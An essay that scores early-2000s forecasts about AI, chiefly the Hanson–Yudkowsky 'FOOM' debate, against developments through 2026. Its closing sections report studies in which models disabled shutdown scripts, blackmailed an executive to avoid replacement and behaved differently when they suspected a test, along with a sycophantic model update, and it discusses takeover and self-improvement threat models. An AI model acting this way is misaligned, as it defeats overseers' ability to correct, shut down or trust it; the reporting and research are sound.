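Less than three years later, AI was solving famous open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof, which OpenAI published on 8 September, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for a later proof with no outside force, so the dispute matters more for who gets credit than for what AI can do.

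On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November and settles a much deeper question about the primes than Srednicki's. His exact test is hard to run now because the models have presumably read the elementary proof.

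Aaronson reported in 2023 that many of his academic colleagues thought language models would never produce fundamentally new ideas, but he didn't know whether they were right. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction. That is strong evidence against his colleagues' view, at least in mathematics.

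Critics who thought computers would stay brittle can point to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Google researchers built the questions from ones that some model had previously got wrong. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

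Some of the brittleness that Lanier described remains, as does some of the difficulty with images that Koch and Tononi described, but both now appear as occasional errors by systems that are nearly always right on a single try. The critics had expected such weaknesses to keep machines from doing difficult intellectual work, but machines have done it anyway. In mathematics, a system can fail many times and still succeed if a reliable check finds the correct proof. Errors matter more in tasks that have no such check.

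### What Searle denied

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book in The New York Review of Books. He accepted for the sake of argument that computers would gain every ability Kurzweil predicted, but denied that this would give them understanding or consciousness. No result a computer achieves in mathematics can therefore refute his argument.

John Searle first published his Chinese Room argument in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. If the rulebook is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He thought neural networks made no difference, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network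 can.

Searle applied the Chinese Room argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but Searle argued that its symbols represented chess only to its programmers. He wrote that a simulation of thinking does not think, just as a simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. Moravec (1999) replied in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* that the Chinese Room exposed a gulf between traditional philosophical intuitions and the new sciences of mind.

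The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* don't support Searle's argument either, because people who understand things also make mistakes, and a man with a perfect rulebook would make none and still understand nothing. Searle admitted that he couldn't prove a computer wasn't conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair. His claim is therefore undecided, and better machines may never settle it. Armstrong and colleagues think the intuitions behind the Chinese Room yield some testable predictions, mostly criticisms of the AI research of Searle's time, though they note that whoever makes an argument may reject predictions others draw from it. Searle left little room for such predictions in his reply to Kurzweil, where he conceded everything about how well machines could perform.

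It also leaves most of the worry about AI intact. In Searle's view Deep Blue was not really playing chess, but Kasparov lost.

### Whether the subject was worth discussing

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered less. He also argued that talk of the singularity diverted public debate from problems that technology was already causing.

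Nordmann's historical argument is hard to score because it depends on which inventions one counts. One reader replied that past acceleration was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could muster enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI. Nordmann's view of what deserved debate is a value judgement, but he assumed that AI would stay speculative. By 2026, AI systems were causing the kind of immediate problems he wanted people to discuss.

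The AI researchers who studied the question were more polite. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the leading machine learning researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Horvitz (2014) writes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied near-term concerns, another speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical questions.

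The interim report of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel also suggested reassuring people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely. It did not deny that the subject deserved study, and Horvitz traces a planned hundred-year study of AI to the panel.

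Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. It is still unclear whether an intelligence explosion will happen. But the panel's view soon lost support among AI researchers, and the outsiders had raised the alarm before there was evidence to change the researchers' minds.

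### What they got right

The critics did much better on brains and nanotechnology. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and neuroscientists still can't read the code a brain uses to store memories, as Horgan's sources warned. Lanier expected that building anything complex with nanotechnology would "probably turn out to be much harder than we now imagine". He has been right so far, while the people he was criticising expected such nanotechnology early in the century.

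Nordmann also chose a good example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain–machine interface, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts projected that the interface would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that going much faster would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain processes. No interface was as fast as speech by 2020, although the devices have improved a great deal since.

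These real successes probably made the critics' wider conclusion look safer than it was. Kurzweil had presented brain scanning, nanotechnology and AI as a package. His critics were right that parts of it were far behind schedule, but AI turned out not to need those parts.

### Bad arguments or a reasonable bet

Aaronson said in 2009 that AI might take thousands of years, but he had no argument that it was impossible. In 2014 he thought somebody could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying this. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw how well the new systems worked, and then took a job at OpenAI working on AI safety. In 2023 he wrote that, even with hindsight, he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened.

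He is largely right that nobody found the key to AI that Yudkowsky expected, although new designs such as the transformer, introduced in 2017, helped a great deal. But this defence works only against Yudkowsky, because if AI didn't need a key, the lack of one was no reason to expect a long wait.

Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, replied to Aaronson that in 2010 the theory had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He thought researchers had greatly overestimated both their understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence. This was a failure of theory, as was Lanier's argument about germs and owls. Allen and Greaves made a similar mistake by giving so much weight to understanding the brain.

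Pinker and Moore relied more on experience, which supported them. About half a century earlier, Minsky and the economist Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI research of that period from outside the field, was very prescient. Anyone who bet in 2000 or 2008 against human-level AI within ten years would have won.

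Many critics, however, were more doubtful than AI's record of failure justified. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) that success will come within the next *k* years. The field of AI dates from a conference in 1956, so by 2008 it had gone 52 years without producing human-level AI. The rule gives a chance of 18/71, or about 25%, that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, and 200/253, or about 79%, that it would arrive within two centuries. These estimates are crude because they ignore the growth of computing power, which was a reason to raise them.

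A base rate like that justified betting against AI in any given decade, but it didn't support Hofstadter's doubts about the next couple of centuries or treating thousands of years as the cautious guess. Someone who relied on it alone in 2008 would have been less surprised by the 2020s than someone who believed Hofstadter or Lanier.

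## The 2008 debate over a sudden leap in AI ability

Hanson, who did not share Pinker's or Hofstadter's doubts, agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and would matter enormously. In late 2008 they debated how it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights to build an AI that improved itself and outgrew the rest of the world within weeks or hours. The goals of that single program would then decide the future, so nearly everything would depend on the people who built it. Hanson expected many AIs, with their owners and suppliers, to improve together as an economy does, in which case competition, contracts and courts would still help shape the outcome. Page numbers refer to the collected debate by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

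### UberTool

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool (pp. 3–4). It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it (pp. 6–10). Engelbart's team used its own tools to build better ones, and in 1968 it showed the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

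He also listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead (pp. 12–14). Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They shrink when firms need one another's products, share standards or can't keep secrets. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input (p. 15). He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

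### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky explained recursivity with a bond (pp. 244–245). If an investor spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows in proportion to the total so far, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution, *y* = *e*^(*mt*), is exponential. In his account, human brains of roughly constant quality had produced all technology up to then, but an AI that could redesign its own thinking would change the designer itself. He didn't believe anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and used them only to argue that past trends wouldn't continue.

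Feedback can also die out. Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified some of its own rules, made a few improvements and then stopped (p. 248). Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which fades if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006 (pp. 238–239). He therefore expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or FOOM" (p. 249). Steady progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

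He also expected a jump because natural selection had turned an ape's brain into a human one without visibly slowing down (p. 244). He thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet (p. 261), and he expected a further jump once it understood AI theory as well as human researchers do (p. 268).

Hanson mostly objected to the method. New theories are easy to invent, he wrote, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future (pp. 270–271). Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well (p. 272). The concession was fair, but it doesn't make the untested theory reliable.

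### The 2023 scorecard

The writer 1a3orn scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Using one long document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's good or bad forecasts. 1a3orn mostly chose claims that the two men repeated and that about fifteen years of evidence could test, then applied the surprise test. 1a3orn admitted to skimming parts that seemed irrelevant, such as a passage on the origin of life, and thought missing a claim was a more likely mistake than badly misjudging one.

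1a3orn found five claims fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on whether AI would come before emulated brains. Hanson won on whether AIs could share what they learn, whether improvements would spread between projects, and whether computing power mattered more than algorithms. The verdict on other claims, about human knowledge and simple designs, depended too much on how generously one read them. Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

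The scorecard leaves out FOOM itself because it covers only claims that strong evidence could already test. Several of its verdicts also look different three years later.

### Cyc and emulated brains

Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, was *borne out*. He said he wouldn't fear it even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the Moon (p. 229). By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind (pp. 496–497).

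Yudkowsky's reasoning has held up less well. He proposed replacing every English name in a supposed AI with a random symbol, to see what it could still do (p. 228). A chess computer would still play as well, but Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action, and that scrambling a person's words would wreck their conversation too (p. 229). Most of the knowledge in language models came from words. Hanson was wrong to pick Cyc, but he was right that an AI would need a great deal of knowledge.

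A whole-brain emulation, or "em", is a scanned human brain running as software. Hanson thought ems were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first (p. 26), while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for this because both men were so unsure about dates. AI has since moved much further ahead and nobody has emulated a human brain, so Yudkowsky's forecast is *borne out* so far. This counts only a little against Hanson, who gave ems only a slight edge.

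### What AIs can share

If AIs can easily trade what they know, one project will find it hard to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky expected such trade to be difficult. Two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language", he wrote, even if they ran the same code (p. 278). He had also seen too many incompatible designs at AGI conferences to imagine any two of them exchanging knowledge.

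Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converge (p. 339). AI did converge, in that nearly every leading system is now a neural network and most use the transformer design. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner, pointing out that developers adapt language models to handle images and reuse one network's internal representations in other systems. They can also merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

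That verdict gives Hanson slightly too much credit. Averaging works best when both networks began as copies of the same one, and nobody can simply copy the knowledge of one language model into another that was trained separately. Developers often train a new model from scratch on much the same text as the last. Yudkowsky had predicted something like this, writing that if computing was cheap, it would be easier to share the data and let each AI do its own learning (p. 280). But developers can also train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation, which passes on abilities without any common internal language. The claim is *mixed* because Hanson was right that knowledge would spread and Yudkowsky was partly right about the obstacles.

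Yudkowsky also argued that improvements to one AI would "stay put, not spread" if AI projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008 (p. 281). Projects have since become more compatible, and a better transformer now helps with speech, images and text. 1a3orn judged Yudkowsky "pretty clearly wrong".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more evidence that improvements can spread between AI developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic would have much less reason to hide its improvements if they couldn't spread.

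Hanson's claim that improvements would transfer is *borne out*. Owners can still prevent this by keeping their improvements secret, but he allowed for that. He listed leaks among the things that shrink a lead, and UberTool, his hypothetical company, kept its best improvements to itself.

### The desktop from 1996

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power around 2008. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had overestimated how much a mind needs. He suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (pp. 256–257), arguing that evolution hadn't designed the brain very cleverly and that neurons are extremely slow. He called the estimate a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it", but it reflected a view he held throughout the debate. He expected better algorithms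 to account for most of the gains in an intelligence explosion (p. 627), though he couldn't rule out that a large agency would build the first AI on huge amounts of hardware (p. 628).

Hanson said less about hardware, but in 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). The following year a neural network called AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. According to 1a3orn, its most important feature was that it ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network in a week. The computing power behind leading AI systems then doubled about every six months until 2020, which would have been very surprising to anyone who believed Yudkowsky.

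He had also come close to describing the method that worked. His list of ways to avoid understanding intelligence included buying a supercomputer as fast as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it (p. 346). When an acquaintance asked whether he used neural networks, he replied, "I think emphatically not" (p. 344).

Yudkowsky later attributed the industry's reliance on computing power to the limitations of its researchers. He may be right, since nobody can show that a 1996 desktop couldn't run a powerful AI. His claim about what is possible is therefore *undecided*, but his emphasis on algorithms *failed* as a forecast of how people would reach powerful AI.

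Algorithms still mattered a great deal. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It also found that growth in computing power contributed more to progress over the period than algorithms did.

Software may now be gaining importance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, although the people finding better algorithms have enormous numbers of chips to test them on.

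### Human knowledge and general minds

Hanson thought human power came mainly from accumulated culture. If somebody gave a group of humans better brains and left them alone in a forest, he said, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them (p. 449). Yudkowsky credited brain architecture, arguing that better-designed brains had let humans beat animals that had millions of years more practice (p. 448).

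In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero had vindicated him. This DeepMind program learned to play Go at a superhuman level in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. He wrote that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge.

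Language models then became far more general than any game-playing program by learning from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn noted that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists more authors for the data than for the architecture. 1a3orn thought neither man could claim that events had proved him right.

Hanson made one remark that looks bad now, when he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (p. 341). He can reply that text written by people isn't raw data, since it contains the content he thought an AI would need. But someone who believed him in 2008 would hardly have expected one fairly simple network to learn so much from unsorted web pages.

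By 2026 the best systems learned first from human text and then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works especially well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AlphaGo Zero was trained in a similar way. AI has since proved theorems that no person had proved.

AI models do less well when nobody can define success precisely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The claim that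 human content matters little is *mixed*. AI can now go beyond human knowledge in some fields, but it got there by first absorbing human knowledge.

Yudkowsky later recalled that Hanson had expected developers to train AIs separately for each domain, in which case something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shouldn't have existed. He also remembered arguing that a fairly simple design could be as general as GPT-3, but 1a3orn couldn't trace this second recollection.

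Yudkowsky made a related prediction in the debate. He compared an AI with human-like ability in only one job to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers (p. 277). He didn't think anyone could replace a human biology researcher with a machine that couldn't learn many other jobs. He also rejected the idea that specialised AIs would match people only collectively, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson (pp. 275–276). In 2023, 1a3orn thought it was too early to judge. The same models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, so this prediction is *borne out* so far. It is still unclear whether he also predicted that the design would be simple.

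### Ten insights or thousands

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would take AI from below human level to above it (p. 445), and thought only one or two of them might be very important (p. 450). Hanson thought powerful insights were rare (p. 496). He made fun of the idea of a sudden leap by imagining a "city-ularity", in which brilliant theorists discover the mathematics of cities, design a perfect one and use the profits to conquer everyone else (pp. 231–233). Nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting lots of details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

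1a3orn found that modern AI looked more like Hanson's description. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of little things. But a defender of Yudkowsky could list a few big ideas behind modern AI, with the transformer near the top. Much of the difference between generations of models also came from scale, which hardly counts as an insight, big or small.

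The verdict on this claim is *mixed*, though Hanson was right about more of it than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was right that a few ideas would matter enormously. But he also thought that the people who had them would be able to build the AI themselves, and the Singularity Institute's own attempts produced nothing. Instead, large companies took ideas that were often public and spent years making them work.

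Overall, the two men score closer than they did in 2023. Yudkowsky now gets credit for generality, and Hanson's win on sharing is only partial. Three of Hanson's successes also came largely from everyone building large transformers, which made designs converge, improvements spread and chips decisive. Counting them separately makes his record look better than it is. He still comes out slightly ahead, mainly because computing power mattered most to AI in these years and he took it more seriously than Yudkowsky did.

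### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2008 nobody could measure whether AI was improving AI, but METR has now tried. Its team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of tasks with checkable answers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

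These figures are uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up after slower progress. AI also does best on checkable tasks. Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

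If the overall rate of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats an AI's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. If compute grows at rate *k* and efficiency at rate *a*, capability grows at *a* + *k*. Doubling that rate without faster growth in compute requires efficiency to grow at 2*a* + *k*, which is 2 + *k*/*a* times its old rate. Cotra puts this at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

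Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that if labour and experiments matter about equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to about 10 times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes for everyone else.

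The amount of code written is a poor measure of research output. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that eight times as much code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research. If everyone spent half their time on work other than coding, and nothing could replace that work, even instant coding could only double output.

Cotra's calculation bears on both debaters' positions. A tenfold speedup in thinking has perhaps doubled the rate of progress, because thinking is only one ingredient and the easy discoveries run out. Hanson would expect such diminishing returns. But Cotra also thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that simply extrapolating it would give superintelligence within a year. In September, before METR published its results, the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical about self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). METR found no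 obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

AI has contributed to its own improvement for at least several months, and so far progress has sped up but people can still follow it. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, who thought a middle course between stagnation and a sudden leap very unlikely. It doesn't refute him, because people are still part of the self-improvement loop. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR found that AI had yet to carry out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

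Yudkowsky had described a future much like the last few years. Programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that did many tasks well but couldn't redesign itself. It would use huge amounts of hardware and improve fairly smoothly, because researchers kept working on it (p. 274). He thought this less likely than a sudden takeoff and said that if it happened, it would count against him "to some degree" (p. 275). It should count against him, though he deserves some credit for saying so in advance.

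Large teams of AI agents don't fit Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view very well. Yudkowsky argued that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists talking to each other can't match one mind that has read all their papers (p. 264). OpenAI nevertheless solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents. But those agents all worked for one company, whereas Hanson had imagined trade across a whole economy.

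### Whether a small team could still do it

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, gave a different defence of Yudkowsky in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*. He thinks language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that somebody will instead discover a kind of AI that learns more like the human brain and needs far less computing power. He argues that this AI could go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent with very little further research, so a small group might build it before anyone else noticed. On this view, the enormous cost of language models is not evidence against the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

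The argument is coherent, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. But the argument defends Yudkowsky's forecast by applying it to a technology that nobody has built yet. It also depends on progress in language models stalling, which looked more plausible in 2025 than it does now, after a year in which they helped settle famous mathematical problems. If a much more efficient method exists, the big companies' AI systems may well find it first, and those companies own the most chips to run it on.

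### What would settle the rest

Yudkowsky's central claim has two parts, speed and locality, and both are *undecided*. Each needs a test that doesn't depend on the other.

During the debate, Yudkowsky changed how fast he said the leap would be. He began with weeks or hours (p. 235), but a few weeks later he wrote that a FOOM taking two years would "still carry the weight of the argument" (p. 403). Hanson replied that the world might then have a year in which to notice the AI and destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years (p. 408). The difference matters now because a two-year takeoff would be compatible with the acceleration METR measured, while a takeoff lasting a few hours would be a very different event.

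Speed can be tested once an AI does all the work of designing its successors, including choosing what to try. If it then makes decades' worth of progress in a few weeks, Yudkowsky was right. If progress continues for several years at a few times its old rate, he was wrong that AI would either flatline or go FOOM. He wrote that a similar outcome shouldn't happen, in which people push an AI from roughly human ability to somewhat beyond it and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly (p. 275). His later argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which led to a bet about mathematics, was largely about how smooth that rise would be.

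Locality depends on the gap between the leading project and its rivals. If the gap stays at a few months while AI takes over the research, growth is spreading much as Hanson expected, at least among large companies. If one company's lead keeps widening until the others can't catch up even with more chips, Yudkowsky was right about locality, however long it takes. Outsiders would need to compare unreleased models to see this, because a company could pull ahead internally while its public products remained similar to its rivals'.

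## Predicted AI behaviour compared with tests and incidents

The speed of a takeoff would matter much less if the AI reliably did what people wanted. Hibbard thought he knew how to build such an AI, but Yudkowsky told him that his method would destroy the world.

### The smiling faces

In 2001 Hibbard proposed a two-step way to give machines an emotion he called love. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more complex ones as a fixed value, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and act on the predictions.

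In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to recognise smiling faces might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence that valued whatever the network accepted might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys, which are much easier to make than happy people.

*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argued that Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard said even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

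Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in *Magical Categories* (2008). He began with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It failed in the field because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is compatible with a vast number of these. He argued that a person rejects the molecular smiley because of everything else that person cares about, which the photographs don't capture. An AI could therefore see that a smiley and a face are different objects and still count both as smiles.

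He also thought the failure would come too late to fix. A weak AI can make people smile only by pleasing them, so it would behave well while people could still correct it. Giving the AI a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't prevent this, because a powerful AI could force people's faces into smiles.

Hibbard reminded Yudkowsky that he had since revised his 2001 idea. In his 2004 version, one process would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by those people's agreement. A second process would learn how to act, reinforced by happiness as the first process currently defined it. The definition could change as the world did. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and wrote in 2008 that the AI could mass-produce things it classed as programmers agreeing. The objection applies to both versions, since a machine that can influence the people who define happiness can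 also influence the definition.

### How both sides came out

Developers now use a method close to Hibbard's, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Hibbard likewise planned to train one machine to recognise what people like, then use its output to reward a more capable one. Developers often collect new comparisons as the main model changes, which resembles his 2004 version. People rate answers instead of showing happiness, but his claim that AI could learn its values from human approval is *borne out* as a description of how developers went about it. Yudkowsky had written that any solution would have to "step outside the paradigm of induction on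 human-labeled training data", but the industry continued to work within that paradigm.

Yudkowsky's warning that such systems would exploit flaws in the signal is also *borne out*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is similar to rewarding an AI for smiles.

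His argument has held up better than his example. Today's image models can easily tell a smiley from a face, as Hibbard expected. But Hibbard also assumed that an AI able to make the distinction would act on it, and evidence from 2026 shows that this doesn't follow. The fear about the galaxy is *undecided*, since no AI has had that kind of power. Hibbard separately worried that companies and governments would choose the values whatever the method.

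### Omohundro's drives

Yudkowsky's example depends on a badly learned goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI could do harm even with a harmless goal. His best-known example is a robot built only to play chess. If it plans well, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if someone gave it a different one. And it has a reason to get more computing power, even if it belongs to someone else, because that would improve its play. Since the same reasoning works for nearly any goal, Omohundro expected these "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

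He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That makes the claim more reasonable but harder to refute, because the makers of a well-behaved AI may have counteracted the drive. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the argument worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, thought in 2008 that highly capable systems would instead be drawn towards ethical behaviour.

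Researchers at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*). They gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could find the shutdown script and change it. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script despite instructions not to interfere. In the most extreme case, this happened in 97% of runs. The rates depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction.

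Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models from several developers, each playing an email assistant at an invented company. The assistant read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

### Whether the scenarios were contrived

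Critics said that experiments like these prove little, because the blackmail scenario put a threat to the model and the means of blackmail in the same inbox and left few other ways out, and because a model trained on thousands of thrillers may just be continuing one. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. In one variation, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. If the model had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it concluded that it was in a test. The result also means that a model may score well on a safety test because it suspects that it is being tested.

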